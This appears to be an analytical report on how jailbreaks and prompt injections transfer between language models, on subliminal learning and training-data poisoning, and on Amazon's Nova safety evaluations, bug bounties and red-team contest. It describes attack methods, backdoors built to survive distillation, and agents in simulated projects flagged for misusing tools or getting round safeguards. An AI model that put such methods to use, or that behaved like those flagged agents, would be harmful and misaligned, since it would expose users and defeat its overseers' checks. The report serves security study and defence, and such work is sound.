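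Transfer was also highly asymmetric. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching from a weak model to a strong one therefore protects a customer from most attacks already in circulation, but switching between two weak models helps much less.

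An attacker who wants to reach many companies at once has an incentive to practise on the model that is hardest to attack. At the competition's success rates, one successful attack would take about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5, compared with 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra effort could be worthwhile if the resulting attack works on half the market.

Some of this transfer may have occurred because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. An attack recorded against Opus 4.5 may therefore have been developed on another model. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks, which worked on nine models in 21 scenarios. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on, so with one replay per attack, small differences between models mean little.

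### Attacks found by a program

In 2023, Andy Zou and others published a program that searches for strings of odd-looking text that stop a model from refusing. The program needs the model's weights to work out which changes to the text bring the model closer to complying. Some of the strings also worked on other models, and this finding started much of the research on whether attacks transfer between models.

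Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted this method to agents that handle email, banking, travel and office messages in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They built attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept the cases where the attack had worked at least once, and tried those on seven other models. Some attacks were designed for one task, while "universal" ones had to work across many.

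| Model attacked | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the attacks came from) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The attacks kept a third to three quarters of their strength within the Qwen family, even on a model nearly 60 times larger, but mostly stopped working outside it. The competition results look quite different, probably because the attacks themselves differ. A string of near-gibberish exploits details of one family's weights, whereas a plausible official notice invented by a person exploits most assistants' trained tendency to follow instructions that look legitimate.

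Other results fall in between. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes attacks that surround a harmful request with an invented conversation. It reports that of 40 such attacks developed on an open model, 28 worked on GPT-5 by one measure, but only 7 by a stricter one. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks developed on a Qwen model worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21% of the time. Researchers choose different attacks, targets and definitions of success, so there's no single transfer rate between rival models, and a figure from one study is weak evidence about another kind of attack.

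### What a fine-tuned model keeps

A company that fine-tunes an open model usually keeps its own version private. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could break such a version by studying only the public original. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models separately on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, programming or maths, producing 40 private versions. The attacker knew which original each version came from but could not send it any questions before the attack.

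Jailbreaks created by running the 2023 method on the original model worked on its private versions between 9% and 40% of the time, depending on the model, in tests with 100 harmful requests. They worked better than jailbreaks created on an unrelated model. To build a stronger attack, the researchers made their own fine-tuned versions as stand-ins, identified patterns inside the original model that were associated with jailbreaks surviving fine-tuning, and searched for more jailbreaks with those patterns. This raised the average success rate to between 63% and 89%.

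The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all of the same requests when asked plainly. A company that checked its new model with a list of forbidden questions would have found nothing wrong.

A good part of this success seems to come from attacks transferring between models in general, rather than from inheritance. When Tan and colleagues prepared their stronger attack on the wrong original, it often still worked more than 60% of the time, though the right original usually did better. The fine-tuning was also light, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. At the largest size, 70 billion weights, success fell to between 52% and 64%. At that size the researchers used only LoRA, a less demanding form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so we don't know what heavier training would do to a model that large.

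Prompt injections show a similar pattern. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares a released model called Laya with several fine-tuned versions of it. Injections hidden in text worked on average 55.8% of the time on Laya, 31.2% on one fine-tuned version and 21.6% on a multilingual one. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate but hardly changed which attacks worked best. Across 45 attack conditions, the success rankings for Laya and a fine-tuned version had a correlation of 0.95. An attacker could therefore use the public model to choose the most promising attacks to try on a private one.

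When the developers included examples of injections in the fine-tuning data, the rate fell to 2.7%. That figure comes from a single training run and could be partly luck, though the gap is much larger than the difference between two ordinary runs (31.2% and 29.5%). *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against machine-made attack strings, reports that strings from a base model stopped working after the model was adapted with LoRA. The two results fit with those of Tan and colleagues if the effect of extra training depends on its purpose. There is reason to expect an old attack to fail after a model is trained to resist it, but not after the model is trained to write better code.

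Simpler defences did little in *One Leak Away*. Adding a reminder to behave safely cut the strong attack's success rate on versions of Llama 2 from 69.6% to 64.8%, and a filter for unnatural text had no effect. The paper's own defence, which secretly reorders and rescales the original model's weights before fine-tuning without changing any of its answers, cut the success rate to 18.2%. It is a bit puzzling that this works so well, since a jailbreak that works on the original must also work on the rearranged copy until fine-tuning begins.

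All these attacks require the original model's weights. Anyone can download Ergo, Amazon's open model, and prepare attacks on the products that companies build from it. Nova's weights are private, so an attacker would have to practise on Nova through Bedrock, where Amazon can watch for suspicious use. This makes the method harder to use against variants from Nova Forge, but they are still at risk because people in the competitions broke models without seeing any weights.

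### What a student model picks up from its teacher

A company that distils a model can remove the teacher's bad answers from the student's training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this filtering may not be enough, because a student can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

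Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation), and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of these lists, and asked the student for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers that the same teacher model had written without that prompt.

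In many cases, the first student named the teacher's animal more often than the second did. The effect was larger with politicians. In one case, a student that learned from ordinary numbers mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one that learned from numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump did so in about 78%. The effect matters for security because the original work found that teachers could pass on harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

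The explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Call these weights θ, and suppose that the teacher gets its trait from a small change d, so that its weights are θ + d. Let J be the table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

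d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's trait or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. This holds whatever the training data is about, because a student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers also copies some of the change that produced them.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The millionth weight in one model does not correspond to the millionth weight in another, so d no longer describes a useful direction for the student. The original experiments showed no transfer between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between the models OLMo and Qwen, whichever was the teacher.

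More recent work has weakened this rule by showing that the effect can occur without a shared start, though it nearly vanishes in most trials. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with very small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students picked up the preference more strongly than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

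Most commercial distillation produces a smaller model, and models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights. Subliminal learning between two sizes was also weak in Tang and colleagues' trials, typically about two points in the 18% of runs that showed it. It is therefore probably a minor risk when a company distills a large Nova model into a small one. The risk could be greater when a company trains a model on text from another version of the same model.

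Even then the effect is fragile. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student that had learned with one system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. Without the system prompt, this dropped to 13%, close to the untrained model's 9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues still saw it under full training, though in a model with only 160 million weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested three models and found almost no effect in one of them, Ministral, but they don't know why.

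An attacker could also plant a backdoor in a teacher, so that it behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors don't reliably pass to a student, since the trigger may never appear in the student's training data. The paper also describes a backdoor that does pass reliably, built by anticipating which data people would use for distillation. A company that distils from a downloaded teacher would have more reason to worry about this kind of backdoor than about accidental traits.

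### Poisoned documents

A weakness can also enter a model during training, before the model is finished and copied. Developers train on enormous amounts of public text, and an attacker can publish documents that teach a model a backdoor. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

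*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. If each document is 1,000 tokens long, that's roughly one millionth of the largest training set. One person could publish a few hundred web pages, but poisoning even 0.1% of that training set would take about 260,000 documents of the same length.

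The main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. This does not show that 250 documents would be enough to make an agent leak passwords, a more complicated behavior that may need many more. The largest model in the experiment is also small by current standards. An attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's filters, the backdoor would have to survive later safety training, and someone would still have to send the trigger to a product that runs the model.

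The result matters for downstream reuse because developers train their models on much of the same public web. The same 250 pages could end up in the training data of several competing companies, so a customer who avoided one supplier might get the same backdoor from another. The experiment didn't test this possibility.

### From a bare model to a finished product

Most of these experiments attack a model with few defenses around it. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues asked suppliers that normally filter inputs or outputs to switch the filters off. Participants could also read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker who emails a stranger's assistant knows much less. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single message. Attackers who can send several messages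 and adjust to the replies might do better.

An attack can fail in a new setting even when the model stays the same. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write injections in ordinary language and optimised them on office, banking and messaging tasks. The injections worked against another copy of GPT-5 about 5% of the time overall, but never on travel-booking tasks, which the researchers had left out of the optimisation. Against the weaker Qwen3-4B, the same approach worked almost as well on travel tasks as on the others. An attacker may therefore need different attacks for two products that run on the same strong model, while one attack could work on both if the model is weak.

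As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack fools the model alone half the time, a filter stops 80% of the attempts that would have worked, and only one product in five gives its assistant the permission the attacker needs. The attack then causes harm in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of cases, so a high transfer rate can still mean a modest risk. *JailBound* lists filtering and other safeguards around Claude, along with differences in the models' size and training, as possible reasons why its attack transferred less often to Claude.

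Protections can share weaknesses too. If 1,000 companies rent the same filter from their cloud provider, an attack that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at the others. Those that gave their assistants broad permissions would all be exposed at once.

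## How Amazon tested its Nova models before release

About half of the injections from the 2026 competition worked when researchers replayed them on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Amazon had published a long safety evaluation of that model the year before and judged it safe to release. The two results are compatible because the competition measured how easily a stranger could take control of an assistant, while Amazon mostly tested whether the model could help its own user do something catastrophic, such as build a biological weapon.

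### Thresholds and who applies them

Amazon set out the rules for these evaluations in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework defines a "critical capability threshold" for each of three dangerous abilities. A model crosses the weapons threshold if its instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person (for example, someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking) to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. In both cases the help must go materially beyond what the person could get from public research or existing tools. The third threshold is the ability to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of AI models that pose severe risks.

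These thresholds are high. A model that gets a novice only halfway to a weapon doesn't meet the first, nor does one that helps only experts. Amazon doesn't tie any threshold to a test score, so someone has to judge whether the results amount to "material" help.

Amazon promises two kinds of evaluation before release. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" checks whether its protections are good enough. If a model reaches the threshold for a dangerous ability, Amazon adds protections such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and tighter security for the weights. It then tests again, and promises not to deploy the model if people could still reliably use that ability.

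If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report it to Amazon's chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice president responsible for the team that built the model. Senior leaders then approve the protections and decide whether to launch. Nobody outside Amazon has a vote, and the report could delay a launch by the senior vice president's own team. The framework has no separate rule for how Amazon's staff may use a model before its public release.

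### Testing what the models know about weapons

Amazon released Nova Premier in April 2025. That July, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) described the first full evaluation under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. In January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) described the same kind of evaluation for a newer, cheaper model. Amazon staff wrote both reports.

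The evaluations start with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can score. These results are from the second report and include the older Nova Pro for comparison.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Choosing the fix for a faulty lab procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
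| Finding and correcting lab mistakes in writing | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking puzzles without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking puzzles with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests. Scores hardly changed on biology facts but roughly doubled on the two harder laboratory tests. On the virology test, both newer models beat expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. This ability also became much cheaper within a year, as Nova 2 Lite costs about a seventh as much as Nova Premier, according to Amazon.

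Answering exam questions is much easier than making a weapon, so Amazon also paid outside specialists to question the models. For Nova Premier, the firm Nemesys Insights chose 120 prompts, half about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as questions it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues give the error rate as 61%, which implies that the model directly answered 44 of about 72 such questions. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for danger.

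Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the model was safe for public release. Both conclusions can be right, because the threshold is about whether a novice could complete the whole project, and a model can answer many dangerous questions without making that possible. But the report's abstract gives only the favourable conclusion and does not mention the 44 answers.

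This test also had no comparison group doing the task without the model, so it could not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Nemesys ran an uplift study for Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the overall weapons threshold but improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics.

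This test led to a repair, but it is hard to tell how well the repair worked. Krishna and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was, how many participants used the model or whether the new filters removed the effect. They also don't say when the study took place. In its December 2025 technical report on Nova 2, Amazon described its assessments as continuing, so some of the work may have finished after customers had access to the model.

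The missing details matter because 800 people can be a small sample. Suppose Nemesys had divided them equally among the four kinds of weapon, and then into groups with and without the model, for 100 people per group. If about half of them succeeded at the task, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be √(2 × 0.25/100), or about 7 percentage points. A real improvement of 10 points would then reach statistical significance only about 30% of the time. The actual design may have been more sensitive, but a finding of no uplift is weak evidence without those details.

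### Hacking puzzles and practice networks

For the cyber threshold, both evaluations used puzzles in which the model must break into a small system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Without guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 puzzles in Cybench (10%), compared with one (2.5%) for the older models. The 7.5% gain that Krishna and colleagues report is in percentage points; the number of solved puzzles quadrupled. With so few puzzles solved, some of the gain could be luck.

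Amazon's security staff also tested whether the models could help with real attacks. They asked Nova Premier to help write malware that security software would miss, and had it search old versions of open-source programs for flaws that later versions fixed. They tested Nova 2.0 Lite on practice networks from Hack The Box, a company that trains security professionals. The model first worked alone, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally alongside a person. The staff saw a slight improvement in cloud security tests and concluded that the model was below the threshold. Outside reviewers checked the results on weapons and AI research, but neither report describes an outside review of the cyber results.

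The reasons for the models' failures aren't always clear. In one puzzle, Nova Premier had worked out a plan of attack when a content filter stopped it. In others it described a correct method but didn't carry it out, which Krishna and colleagues attribute partly to safety training. If they are right, the puzzle score reflects the model's safety training as well as its skill. A maximal capability evaluation should measure only skill, because an attacker may find a way around the safety training. The model may also have been unable to finish, since a correct outline is much easier to write than a working program.

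### Could Nova do AI research by itself?

For the third threshold, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks from AI research. In one task, the agent must repair the damaged part of a language model. Nova Premier worked out the damaged model's dimensions from error messages, but the version it submitted crashed during scoring. Nova 2.0 Lite tried to copy weights from a smaller model into the damaged one and didn't notice that the sizes differed.

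METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had commented on the framework, reviewed Nova Premier's attempts at six tasks. Each solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. METR concluded that the model was below the threshold and that modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change this. However, Amazon's filters had been on during some of the trials, so METR recommended repeating some of these with the filters off, to make sure the model couldn't do more than it had shown. METR's judgement on Nova 2.0 Lite rested mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon had supplied, along with information meant to rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities.

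Amazon also put several copies of Nova Premier into 100 simulated projects, where they had to cooperate or compete using realistic tools. It used other models to judge whether the copies misused the tools or got around safeguards. These models flagged 32.2% of the agents for review, compared with 17.4% for Nova Pro, and flagged at least one agent in 56% of the scenarios. On review, Amazon found no behaviour that crossed a threshold. Of the published tests, this one comes closest to showing how an agent built on Nova might misbehave in a product. Krishna and colleagues don't give equivalent figures for Nova 2.0 Lite, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

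Amazon's technical report also covers Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon tested in detail under its framework with outside assessors, and Nova 2 Omni, which it tested in less detail. The report places all of them below the thresholds but gives no scores for these tests. The fourth model in the family, the voice model Nova 2 Sonic, is not listed for framework evaluation, although Amazon adapted its automated red teaming to Sonic's features.

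### Testing during training

An evaluation just before launch leaves little time to fix what it finds, so Amazon also tested checkpoints of Nova 2, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. It worked with Chatterbox Labs, a testing business within the software company Red Hat. Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues describe the project in a conference poster, *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*. Two of them work for Amazon and two for Chatterbox, which sells the testing software, so both companies had an interest in reporting success.

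The software ran inside Amazon's network and attacked each new version of a model with many jailbreaks. Amazon's training team learned which techniques had worked, but nobody at Amazon saw the prompts. If the trainers had seen them, they could have taught the model to refuse those particular wordings, which would have improved its score without making it much safer. But even general feedback reveals some information when the same test runs repeatedly, so trainers may gradually adapt a model to the techniques in one company's software.

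Coding ability improved as training went on, but resistance to attack didn't improve steadily. In one comparison, an intermediate version was slightly harder to jailbreak than a later one. Dupuy and colleagues explain that trainers also have to stop the model from refusing harmless requests, which can bring back some dangerous answers. A new version of a model is therefore not necessarily safer than the last, even if it is better at everything else.

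The averages also hid a difference between the two latest versions, which had similar overall attack success rates but were vulnerable to different techniques. If one version failed against each of ten techniques 10% of the time, and another always failed against one technique but never against the other nine, both would average 10%. But an attacker who tried all ten would always break the second version, while the first would resist all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The tests also showed that combining techniques could make attacks more successful.

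Another model judged whether each attack had worked, and the team updated this judge to keep its accuracy above 95%. That accuracy may be too low when successful attacks are rare. If 2% of attacks work and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the measured success rate will be 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%, and most of the recorded successes will be false alarms. Halving the true rate from 4% to 2% would lower the measured rate only from 8.6% to 6.8%.

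No fixed collection of attacks can guarantee that better scores mean real-world robustness, though Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues write in *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds* that escalating the attacks "guaranteed" this. The poster states more cautiously that this testing can't be credited with all of the models' improvement on separate internal tests.

### What still holds for a customer's own version

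These findings all describe models that Amazon finished. Nova Forge lets a customer take over before that point. It became generally available on December 2, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). The customer picks a checkpoint from early, middle or late training and continues training from there on a mix of its own data and Amazon's, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*. The customer can also train the model by trial and error, using its own software to score the results, and can configure the model's safety and moderation settings.

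The benchmark scores are the findings most likely to still apply after a customer trains the model further, at least as a rough minimum. Adding insurance contracts to the training data won't remove information about viruses from the model, though it could make the model somewhat worse at using it. New data can also raise a score. Nimbus Therapeutics, a customer quoted in AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, is using Forge to build an assistant for drug discovery. The company reports that its version of Nova 2 Lite beats Claude Sonnet 4 by 20–50% at predicting the properties of molecules. This work is legitimate and valuable, but Amazon's score of 71% on hazardous chemistry may be too low for a model with this extra training.

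Findings about refusals are much less likely to carry over. Refusal training comes late, so a customer who starts from an early checkpoint gets a model that has missed some or all of it. AWS says mixing in its own data helps preserve the safety benefits, but it gives no measurements. Amazon also says it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning, which should help with a finished model but not with a checkpoint from before that training. METR's reassurance is also limited, because it covered only modest fine-tuning and the threshold for AI research.

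The filters can change as well. Amazon checks a model's answers with a second model, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* calls an "output model". Since October 2025, Amazon has let approved customers of Nova Lite and Nova Pro adjust the moderation of safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). They can't change the protections for children and privacy. Customers can have good reasons to loosen the filters. Reddit, for example, uses Forge for content moderation, and a moderation model that refused to read abusive posts would be useless. But Amazon ran some of its tests with the filters on, and any result that depended on them no longer applies once a customer loosens them.

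Amazon's framework covers models that Amazon develops, and in it Amazon promises to evaluate a model again before a major update. The framework includes no such promise for versions that customers train. A customer could repeat the public benchmarks on its own version, but not a study with 800 participants.

Amazon has even less control over Ergo, its open model, because people who run it at home don't have to use Amazon's filters. The Nova results are a poor guide to what Ergo can do, because Ergo is far better at technical work. Amazon reports that it completes 74.2% of the tasks on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

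### Testing a model and testing a product

Nova Act, the agent that operates websites, runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues describe their results as indicative of that version too. This is reasonable for results about the model's knowledge of how to culture a virus. But for someone using Nova Act to book a hotel, a more likely risk is a web page with hidden instructions, and the report doesn't measure how often the agent would follow them.

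A stranger's email could make a home assistant unlock the front door only if the assistant reads the email, follows an instruction hidden in it and has access to the lock, and the lock opens without a PIN. Of these conditions, only whether the assistant follows the instruction depends mainly on the model. Amazon's thresholds don't cover any of them, since opening a door takes no expert knowledge. Amazon tests for prompt injection elsewhere. It says that its automated red teaming includes tests of agents and that several outside companies assessed Nova 2's guardrails, though the technical report doesn't give their attack success rates.

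In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team argue for testing whole systems. They recommend that testers consider what a system can do and what harm could follow before choosing attacks. In one of their cases, a video-processing service contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could have uploaded a file that made the service send requests into its own internal network. Testing only the model would have missed this flaw because it was in FFmpeg. The paper also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, since a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

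The paper's advice is persuasive, but it rests on a collection of lessons and chosen cases, and the paper doesn't measure how many more flaws whole-system testing finds. The advice is also easier for Microsoft to follow when it owns both the product and the systems around the model. Amazon could test Alexa+ and Nova Act this way, but not everything its customers build. If testers spent two days on each of Bedrock's 225,000 customers, the work would take about 2,000 person-years, and many of the products would have changed before the testers finished.

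AWS's *Responsible use* also applies shared responsibility to safety measures for AI models, which leaves the rest of the testing to customers. The dental practice could set up a copy of its booking assistant with invented patients, send it emails containing hidden instructions, and count how often it cancels the wrong appointment. If 300 attempts all failed, the practice could be about 95% confident that those kinds of email work less than 1% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. It would still know little about emails it hadn't thought of, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the model, the filters or the assistant's permissions changed.

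### What Amazon can see after release

Monitoring after release could catch problems that testing misses. Amazon says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that Bedrock doesn't store or review customers' prompts or the models' answers. Instead, Amazon relies on software that checks content for abuse as it passes through. It takes the same approach to Forge models that customers run on SageMaker, its service for training and hosting models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes programs that sort content into harmful categories without human review.

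Software of this kind can detect a request for malware or an answer that encourages violence, and it can count an account's warnings without storing the text. It will have much more trouble detecting the email whose injected instructions unlock a door. The command to the lock looks the same whether the owner or a burglar caused it, and the software may be unable to determine who wrote the email or whether anybody was at home. If the same injection reaches 50 customers, Amazon may see 50 ordinary requests. When a customer reports the problem a week later, Amazon can examine the conversation only if the customer kept a record of it.

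The order in which Nova handles a request may leave another gap. In the HAIP report, Amazon describes how the earlier Nova models filter the user's prompt, add material such as documents from a company's knowledge base, write an answer, and then filter the answer. A hidden instruction in one of the documents would therefore arrive after the input filter had finished. The description is only a summary, and Amazon may check documents at some other point. The output filter would still run, but it might not block an answer that contains nothing offensive.

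Amazon's choice not to store every prompt is easy to defend. Stored prompts would help investigators, but a hospital has good reason not to want Amazon's staff reading its patients' records, and a large store of prompts would attract thieves. The choice does mean that Nova's developers learn little about how it fails in customers' products. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures against 100 criteria, records that the developers get no usage data from Bedrock, though they do get it from Amazon's own chat site for Nova.

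The Stanford researchers found that Amazon doesn't disclose how much people use Nova, in which countries, or how many users its own Nova-based products have. It also doesn't publish how often it acts against customers who break its rules, or how it would report misuse. It doesn't release the prompts and code that others would need to repeat its risk tests, or results from before and after it added its protections, which would show how much of a good score comes from those protections. Amazon names its outside evaluators and says it pays them, but doesn't disclose the terms, such as who decides whether the results are published.

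Other companies have similar gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which includes the Amazon report, gives developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of this fall may come from new criteria and newly covered companies. The index scores openness rather than safety, so Amazon earned a point for stating that it doesn't coordinate its evaluations with any government body.

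## Bug bounties and the reporting of flaws that affect several companies

A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to report flaws that Amazon's own tests and monitoring may miss. In November 2025, Amazon opened an invitation-only bounty that covers Nova and some of the company's AI applications. It pays between $200 and $25,000 for prompt injections and jailbreaks "with security impact", for other weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in practice, and for ways of getting a model to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Amazon justified the bounty by citing the growing range of products that run on Nova.

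An older programme, still open to everyone, had already paid more than $55,000 for over 30 confirmed flaws in Amazon's AI applications, or about $1,800 each. According to heise's *Google*, Google's first AI security event, in Tokyo, paid $400,000 for 70 valid reports, or about $5,700 each. The flaws in Tokyo may have been more serious, so the difference doesn't prove that Amazon underpays.

Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results from the private programme in 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws it has found or whether anyone has earned the top reward. The programme covers Amazon's Nova models, and in July *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was phasing out most of them, including Premier and Omni. Existing customers can keep using these models, but Amazon no longer prioritises developing them. If a researcher finds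 a flaw in Nova Premier now, Amazon may be reluctant to retrain the model, which would leave customers who still use it exposed.

A separate public bounty for Amazon's devices covers Alexa. It runs on HackerOne, a site that manages bounties for many companies. Under the rules that Amazon posted in November 2025, a bad answer alone earns no reward. For example, someone who gets an assistant to write malicious code earns nothing unless this also harms the security of the application. Amazon closes such reports as "informative", a label that AWS also gave to a report about its cloud agent platform. An email that makes Alexa change a stranger's account would qualify, because the attack affects another person.

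### A tournament between universities

Amazon has spent much more on a contest, the Nova AI Challenge. In 2025, five university teams built AI coding assistants and five others built programs to attack them. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, each team received $250,000 and AWS credits, and the prizes came to another $700,000. The total, excluding the credits, was $3.2 million.

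*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes three tournaments and a final. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every assistant, making 5,000 conversations per tournament, and could send up to five messages in each. The attacker won if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. A program checked the code for flaws, and three security experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with an attack. To save time, the experts mainly judged the attacker's request, so any code written in reply to a malicious request counted as a win, even if the code was harmless.

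An assistant that refused everything would never lose, so Amazon also measured usefulness. It gave each assistant a utility score U, which compares it with the original model and can't exceed 100. The final score was:

share of conversations defended × (U/100)⁴

In the first tournament, one team defended 87.1% of its conversations but had a utility score of 74.66. Its final score was 87.1 × 0.7466⁴ = 27.1, which put it fourth, behind a team that defended 50.3% but stayed fully useful. Amazon also multiplied each attacker's success rate by a diversity score, so that repeating one trick would earn a lower score. But the diversity score compared wording, so a team could raise it by paraphrasing the same attack.

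Sahai and colleagues write that the assistants became consistently safer with each tournament, but their results support this only in part.

| Average over five assistants | First tournament | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations defended | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| Score after the utility adjustment | 48 | 60 | 69 |

Most of the improvement in the adjusted score came from teams learning to protect their assistants without making them less useful. The attackers also improved, and from the second tournament they had 200 unscored conversations with each assistant to look for weaknesses. A nearly flat defence rate could therefore still reflect better defences.

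The assistants improved much more at refusing to help criminals than at writing secure code. Help with cyberattacks fell from 587 conversations in the first tournament to 178 in the third, while insecure code rose slightly, from 967 to 1,039. Sahai and colleagues suggest that telling secure code from insecure code is a harder reasoning task than recognising a malicious request. The insecure code varied in how dangerous it was. The most common fault in the third tournament was a resource leak, where a program doesn't release something it has finished using, such as an open file.

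The best-ranked assistant in the third tournament lost only 14.6% of its conversations overall, but it lost 44.5% of those against the strongest attacker and between 3% and 15.5% against each of the other four. A company running a bounty programme may similarly hear from many competent researchers before it hears from the one whose method works.

A panel of eight experts chose the winners after testing the finalists by hand. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won for defence and Purdue University for attack. The winning attackers tended to start with harmless requests and gradually make them malicious, which worked far better than a single-message jailbreak.

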